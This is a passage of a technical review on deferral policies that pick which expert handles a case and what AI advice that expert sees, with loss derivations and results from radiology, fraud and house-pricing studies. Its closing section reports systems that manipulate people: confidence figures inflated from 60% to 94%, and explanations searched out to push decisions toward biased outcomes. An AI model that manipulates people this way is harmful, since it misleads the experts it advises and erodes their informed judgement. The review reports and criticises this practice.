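No one has tested these predictions on people. They use a curve from 2024, when participants knew the AI as a tool that was right about three times in four. People who learn that a new model is much more accurate may trust a 70% from it more than a 70% from the old one, even though both numbers mean the same thing. A small experiment with the new model, concentrated on assessments between about 30% and 70%, would show whether the curve has changed in the range that affects routing.

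## Learning the routing and the display together

The three-way rule compares the model, an unaided expert and the same expert with advice. An organisation with several experts and several displays has more combinations to compare, and the best expert may depend on the display.

### Why the order of the choices matters

In this example, the two invented doctors from earlier see cases where the model errs 18% of the time, but the second doctor now adopts 90% of correct advice instead of 60%. Their error rates are as follows.

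| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 12% | 16.8% |
| Second doctor | 16% | 9.4% |

A policy that picks the doctor by unaided error rate and then picks the display will choose the first doctor and hide the prediction, which gives an error rate of 12%. It misses the best combination, the second doctor with the prediction on screen, because it rules out the second doctor before accounting for how much the advice would reduce their errors.

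Montreuil and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing every pair of expert and advice source. Write β_j for the fee for consulting expert j and γ_k for the fee for source k, where k = 0 means no advice and costs nothing. The best policy picks the pair with the smallest value of

P(expert j errs | x, source k) + β_j + γ_k

The AI model can be one of the experts, so the three-way rule is a special case. A developer can still choose in two steps, but only by finding the best source for each expert before comparing the experts.

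A source is worth buying for a given expert when its value of information exceeds its fee, but the policy may still do better with a different expert. If showing the prediction cost 0.03, it would be worthwhile for the second doctor, whose error rate falls by 6.6 points. But the second doctor's total would then be 0.124, so the policy should choose the first doctor working alone, at 0.12.

The policy picks the pair before it has the advice. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a bank that can request an account's recent transactions or a report on device activity, and can send either to one of two fraud models. The bank can also request nothing, so it has six pairs to compare. It doesn't yet know what each source contains, so it has to judge the source by how much it helps on average for transactions like the one being checked.

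### A training loss that picks the wrong expert

The rule is simple when the error rates are known, but training a policy to follow it is harder. One natural approach is to multiply a smooth loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can pick the wrong expert however much data the developer has.

Their counterexample has two experts and one source of advice. The costs below are expected errors plus fees.

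| | Cost without advice | Cost with advice | Lowest cost | Profiled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The right choice is expert 1 without advice. In the exponential version of the product loss, each expert has an advice score t, and the policy shows the advice when t is zero or more. For an expert who costs u without advice and v with it, the advice part of the loss is

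u · e^(−t) + v · e^t

This has a minimum of 2√(uv), the expert's *profiled loss*. For expert 1, the best score is about −1.1, so the policy correctly hides the advice. That score multiplies the cost of 0.10 by 3 and the cost of 0.90 by one third, so each contributes 0.3 and the total is 0.60. Expert 2's total is 0.40. The routing part of the loss favors the lower total, so the policy sends the case to expert 2, at twice the necessary cost.

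A smooth loss never reduces the weight of a rejected option to zero, so it penalises expert 1 for how badly they would do with advice that the policy hides. The same mistake occurs whenever expert 1's cost with advice is above 0.40, not only at the extreme value of 0.90. Replacing the exponential with the logistic function doesn't help, since the profiled losses become about 0.33 and 0.28. A developer who used this loss would tend to reject experts who are excellent alone but easily misled by the prediction, even though hiding it would solve the problem.

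### Using the unaided answers that already exist

A safer approach gives every pair its own score and trains the scores together, as Mozannar and Sontag do for labels and deferral. Montreuil and colleagues confirm that the resulting loss is consistent. However, it makes poor use of records that lack some of the advice, as is usual when unaided answers are plentiful and advised ones are scarce.

The standard remedy for missing advice is inverse-probability weighting. If each record has a 50% chance of including the advice, those that do count double and the others contribute nothing to the estimate for the advised expert. The loss scores each option by how far its cost falls below a fixed ceiling, so chance variation in the number of records with advice affects the estimated cost. Suppose the ceiling is 1.1 and an advised expert never errs and charges no fee, so the true cost is zero. If 60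 of 100 records happen to include the advice, the estimated cost is 1.1 − 0.6 × 2 × 1.1 = −0.22. If 40 do, it is 0.22.

Montreuil and colleagues call their repair *reference conditional classification*. The developer picks one expert without advice as the reference and learns three probabilities for each other option:

- how often the reference errs;
- how often the option errs when the reference is right;
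- how often the option errs when the reference is wrong.

In the earlier example, the three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 60%, so the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The calculation doesn't require the two sets of errors to be independent.

This makes the existing unaided answers useful, because every record helps to estimate how often the reference errs. Only the other two probabilities need advised answers. If the reference and the option are the same radiologist without and with advice, those two probabilities are how often a right answer becomes wrong with advice and how often a wrong answer stays wrong. In the example of wrong deferral, the radiologist errs on 16% of films unaided. With advice, they err on 8.3% of the films they would have got right alone and 87.5% of those they would have got wrong, which gives the advised error rate of 21%.

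Suppose a hospital has unaided answers for 10,000 such films and advised answers for a random 1,000 of them. Estimating the advised error rate from the 1,000 advised answers alone would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Using the unaided answers as well would reduce it to 0.95 points, about the same as having 1,800 advised answers alone.

The reduction in variance depends on how well the reference's success predicts the option's. Montreuil and colleagues simulated an option that erred on 10% of cases when the reference was right and 90% when the reference was wrong, with advice on a quarter of the records. Their method had 47.5% less variance than a plain average of the advised records. When the reference's success did not predict the option's, the method did not reduce variance.

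The hospital needs both an unaided and an advised answer to the same film, but a radiologist who has already answered may remember the film or stick to that answer. A colleague's stored answer could serve as the reference, since the reference can come from any unaided expert. But the colleague's mistakes would probably predict the radiologist's mistakes less well, so the saving would be smaller.

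Developers can get by with even less data if they assume that the two conditional probabilities are the same for every kind of case and estimate them from all cases together. The estimates will be biased if the probabilities differ between kinds of case. They may well differ for people, since the dermatologists adopted wrong advice far more often when a source seemed to support it.

### Results with models as the experts

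Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, three language models classified claims as true, false or impossible to settle, and the policy could buy one of four sets of retrieved passages for them. In the other, three statistical models screened transactions for fraud, and the policy could buy progressively more information about the customer. The table gives the average error rate plus fees, with advice fees set at one level.

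| | Claims | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an expert, never buy advice | 0.627 | 0.273 |
| Choose a pair, one score per pair | 0.584 | 0.258 |
| Choose a pair, reference conditional classification | 0.576 | 0.253 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the policy buy advice. The new training method added 0.8 points on claims and 0.5 on fraud, and it had the lowest average loss at every fee the researchers tried. They used the same examples to decide when to stop training and to report the results, so all these figures are probably a little optimistic.

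The method also made better use of incomplete data. With 8,000 purchases of fraud information, a developer could buy all four sources for 2,000 transactions or one source for each of 8,000. The loss was 0.263 with complete information and 0.256 with partial information. On claims, spreading the purchases over more claims was better at every budget, although the method with one score per pair did best at the two smallest budgets.

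All the experts in these experiments were models. A model can answer the same question many times, with and without each source, and not remember its earlier answers. It also doesn't get tired or lose trust in a source. The advice also differed from a displayed prediction, because retrieved passages and customer records contain new evidence, while a prediction often repeats what the expert can already see. The results therefore support the training method but not any particular estimate of how people respond to advice.

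### Learning from logged interactions

Gao and colleagues start from records of people using AI, and their policy makes one more choice. Each action has three parts:

- whether to consult a person;
- what signal to show them, such as the prediction, a warning or a changed confidence figure;
- how to merge their answer with the model's.

If the policy doesn't consult anyone, the model's prediction is final. Otherwise the final answer might be the person's own, or an average of theirs and the model's. Combining the two answers lets the designer use the prediction without showing it. The person answers first, unaided, so the prediction can't influence them.

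The loss on a case is the error of the final answer plus, if the policy consults a person, the cost c(x). Choosing an action requires predicting its loss, so Gao and colleagues train an *outcome model*, which estimates how likely each combination of final answer and true label is after each action. They require the expected losses calculated from these probabilities to be within a tolerance ε of the true expected losses, both for a set of comparison policies chosen in advance and for the policies that the outcome model itself recommends. The probabilities don't have to be right for every case and action.

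The recommended policies need a separate check because the smallest of several predicted losses is likely to underestimate the actual loss, as with the three-way rule.

The outcome model starts by treating every outcome as equally likely. An audit then uses fresh records to search for a policy whose predicted loss is too far from its observed loss. If it finds one, the algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities for the actions that policy takes, and the audit runs again. In one of the paper's experiments, each correction multiplies the probability of an error by e^0.15 or e^(−0.15) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A predicted error rate of 50% that is too high falls to about 46% in one step.

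When the outcome model passes the audit, the policy it recommends satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss among the comparison policies + 2ε + log(number of actions) / τ

One ε covers the gap between the recommended policy's predicted and true losses, and the other covers the same gap for the best comparison policy. The last term arises because the policy in the theorem randomises slightly between actions. This policy favours the action with the smallest predicted loss more strongly as τ increases. The guarantee can be loose. With the tolerance of 0.05 used in that experiment, it allows a loss ten points above that of the best comparison policy even without the last term, and many of the margins that decide routing are smaller than that.

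The guarantee also depends on coverage, meaning that every action must have at least probability γ of appearing in the records for every kind of case. The number of records sufficient for one audit grows in proportion to 1/(γ²ε²), and with a menu of 41 actions, γ can be at most about 2.4%.

With this approach, one outcome model can serve many costs and loss functions. If a specialist becomes twice as expensive to consult, the developer adds the new cost to the predicted losses and again picks the option with the smallest total, without retraining the model. The model also needs no retraining if a hospital decides to count a missed disease five times as much as a false alarm.

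This works only if the change doesn't affect how people respond to a given display. But it may, because experts receive fewer and different cases when the cost is higher. Pesenti and colleagues found that people's accuracy on the same kinds of galaxy images changed with the mix of images, so an outcome model learned under the old cost could be wrong under the new one.

### Tests on simulated people, radiologists and house buyers

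Gao and colleagues ran one set of tests on the questions about paintings and sarcasm from Vodrahalli and colleagues. Gao's team fitted the two-stage response model to part of the human data, used it to simulate people's responses to different displays, and measured the learned policies' accuracy with the same simulator rather than with real people. The table shows the results when consulting people was free, and the brackets give the share of questions on which each policy consulted them.

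| | Paintings | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Always consult, original advice | 76.8% (100%) | 72.2% (100%) |
| Always consult, changed confidence figures | 77.6% (100%) | 73.3% (100%) |
| Best fixed policy | 77.7% (0%) | 79.2% (23%) |
| Learned policy, boosting | 77.8% (18%) | 78.5% (38%) |
| Learned policy, neural network | 77.7% (4%) | 80.6% (10%) |

The learned policies mostly did not consult people. On the paintings, this was about as accurate as any other approach, and once the penalty for consulting a person reached 0.1, the policies left every painting to the AI. On the sarcasm task, the neural network was three points more accurate than the AI alone while consulting people on only a tenth of the comments. These tests therefore provide more evidence about when to automate than about what to show an expert on a deferred case.

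The policies also used the person's initial confidence and whether that person agreed with the AI, information that most deferral systems lack. The person had therefore already answered before the policy decided whether to "consult" them, and the penalty for consulting covered only the further consultation. In a hospital, obtaining that first answer would use up most of the radiologist time that deferral is supposed to save.

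When the researchers reduced the AI's accuracy to about 60%, the policies consulted people more often. When consultation was free, they consulted people on 27% to 60% of paintings and 34% to 75% of comments. The policies' accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the best alternative.

The radiologist data provide better evidence because they contain real responses to real displays. Gao and colleagues used some of the data from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 159 radiologists each read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities and others without. Their policy assigned each case to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist with the AI. It based this choice on the image, the AI's probability and the type of finding, so it didn't need a first answer from the radiologist. The researchers trained the policy on data from 259 patients and tested it on data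 from 65.

They scored each reported probability by how close it was to the truth, so reporting 80% for a finding that is present scores 0.80. When consulting a radiologist was free, the best single choice for both findings was a radiologist with the AI.

| | Airspace opacity | Cardiomediastinal abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| Radiologist with AI on every case | 0.771 | 0.743 |
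| Learned policy | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Cases the policy left to the AI | 4 | 14 |
| Cases it sent to an unaided radiologist | 39 | 4 |
| Cases it sent to a radiologist with AI | 22 | 47 |

The best display depended on the finding. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the policy hid the AI's probability on most of the films it sent to radiologists, but for cardiomediastinal abnormality (an unusual outline of the heart or the centre of the chest), it nearly always showed the probability. A policy with one display for all deferred cases could not vary the display by finding.

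On cardiomediastinal abnormality, however, the learned policy scored no higher than the AI alone, even though it consulted a radiologist on 51 of the 65 films. A much simpler rule, using the AI alone for this finding and a radiologist with the AI for airspace opacity, would have achieved about half of the policy's overall advantage over the best single choice. The rest came from choosing film by film on airspace opacity, where the policy gained 0.024.

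That gain comes from a small test set, and Gao and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. The patients all came from Stanford University's healthcare system, according to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which describes the same collection of 324 cases. The score is also flawed because a radiologist who believes a finding is 70% likely gets the highest expected score by reporting 100%. A display that only made radiologists report more extreme probabilities could therefore appear to make them more accurate.

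The policy consulted radiologists less often as the cost rose. At a cost of 0.02, it consulted them on 54% of films for airspace opacity and on one film for cardiomediastinal abnormality. At 0.10, it left everything to the AI.

In the last experiment, people had estimated the prices of 240 houses, seen a prediction from one of two AI models with one of three kinds of explanation, and revised their estimates. The policy could use a person's first estimate or either model's prediction, or ask for a revision under any of the six displays. The best fixed choice was to use one of the AI models every time, which gave an average error of 13.4%. The learned policy's error was 10.5% in simulation and 10.6% when the researchers checked it against the recorded answers.

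Choosing displays contributed almost nothing to this improvement. The policy asked for a revision on 29 of 1,044 estimates, and the person had seen the display it selected in only five of those cases. Without the option of asking for revisions, the error was still 10.6%. The improvement over the fixed choice also disappeared in one of two repeats with different random splits of the participants, where the learned policy's error was 13.9% and the fixed choice's was 13.8%.

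### What each method needs

The two methods suit different kinds of data.

| | Montreuil and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known when the policy decides | The case, but not the content of the advice | The case and the model's prediction, and in two tests the person's first answer |
| Data on every record | True label and each expert's answer without advice | True label and the final answer after one action |
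| Further data | Experts' answers with a random selection of sources | Some chance of every action on every kind of case |
| Evidence from people | None | Recorded answers from radiologists and from people pricing houses, and a simulator fitted to human answers |

A deferral system usually has the model's prediction before it decides who should handle the case. A developer using Montreuil and colleagues' method could include that prediction in the case description and treat displaying it as the advice. The policy could then hide predictions that look likely to mislead. The method can also handle new fees without retraining, since the fees enter only the final comparison. But it estimates the expected value of one chosen loss, so a hospital that changed the penalty for a missed disease would need to fit new estimates.

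Reference conditional classification looks more practical for an organisation with many unaided labels and a small budget for new experiments. A company that already varies its displays at random could use the method of Gao and colleagues without collecting a matching unaided answer for every case. Neither research group has tested a learned policy on people who knew it determined what they saw.

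### The objection to steering experts

A policy that chooses displays for their effect on people's answers steers those people, and it may mislead them if it can choose any display that lowers the predicted loss. The display options for the painting and sarcasm tasks included altered confidence figures. At the most extreme setting, a prediction with 60% confidence would appear as 94%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues, who devised these changes, accept the objection but reply that people are poor at interpreting probabilities. Someone who sees 70% may not understand what it means, so a changed figure could be a "nudge" that helps them use the information properly. They argue that the method could even be used in practice if the model of human behaviour is accurate enough. They didn't test how people adapt to altered figures over time.

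A model of human behaviour can also be used to steer people's decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendation and to an explanation of which features supported it. They then kept the recommendations the same and searched for explanations that would push people towards chosen answers. The explanations still had to support the recommendations, but they didn't have to reflect how the AI had reached them, because the search started from random numbers and didn't use the AI model.

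When Li and Yin aimed for more accurate answers, accuracy improved on three of four tasks. When they aimed for biased answers, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, people's decisions became significantly more unfair on three of the four tasks by at least one measure. People rated the manipulated explanations as no less useful or transparent than ordinary ones. This doesn't prove they would have missed the manipulation if asked to look for it, since each person saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't compare the two.

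The framework of Gao and colleagues makes this concern more serious because its main advantage is letting the developer change the objective without retraining. A hospital could replace a loss that counts diagnostic errors with one that also rewards expensive follow-up tests, and the policy would start choosing displays that led doctors to order more of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the risks of manipulation and overreliance on AI, and call for transparency, auditing and safeguards. Li and Yin recommend teaching users how to interpret explanations and protecting the records of people's interactions with AI, because anyone who has those records can train a model of this kind.

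Steering can also defeat its own purpose if it loses people's trust. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for some people, 70% for others and 80% for the rest. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw accurate confidence figures (41% compared with 28%), and the advice raised their accuracy by less (7.2 points compared with 11.9).

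The finding that exaggerated confidence helps, which this seems to contradict, came from research with more accurate advice. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggeration raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time and by only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. At 70%, exaggeration could easily do harm. A deferral policy sends people the cases on which the model is least reliable, so exaggerated confidence is especially risky on those cases.

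In another experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on its performance. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their final accuracy was no better. The same kind of information didn't significantly reduce trust in the well-calibrated AI, so the loss of trust seems to come from learning that the confidence figures were wrong, not from the disclosure itself. If a policy relies on exaggerated figures, its recorded adoption rates would stop being accurate once the experts found out.

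A developer can avoid much of this problem by letting the policy choose only among honest displays. In the radiologist test, the policy could only show the AI's actual probability or hide it, and it still chose different displays for different findings. In the simulations, changing the confidence figures raised accuracy by only about one point when the policy always consulted people. On sarcasm, choosing when to consult them and how to merge the answers added several more points.

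A designer has to either show or hide a prediction, and both influence the expert. An honest policy can keep working after it is explained, as the financial adviser tested by Wolczynski and colleagues did, but a policy that shows 60% as 94% would probably stop working if its designer explained it to the experts.
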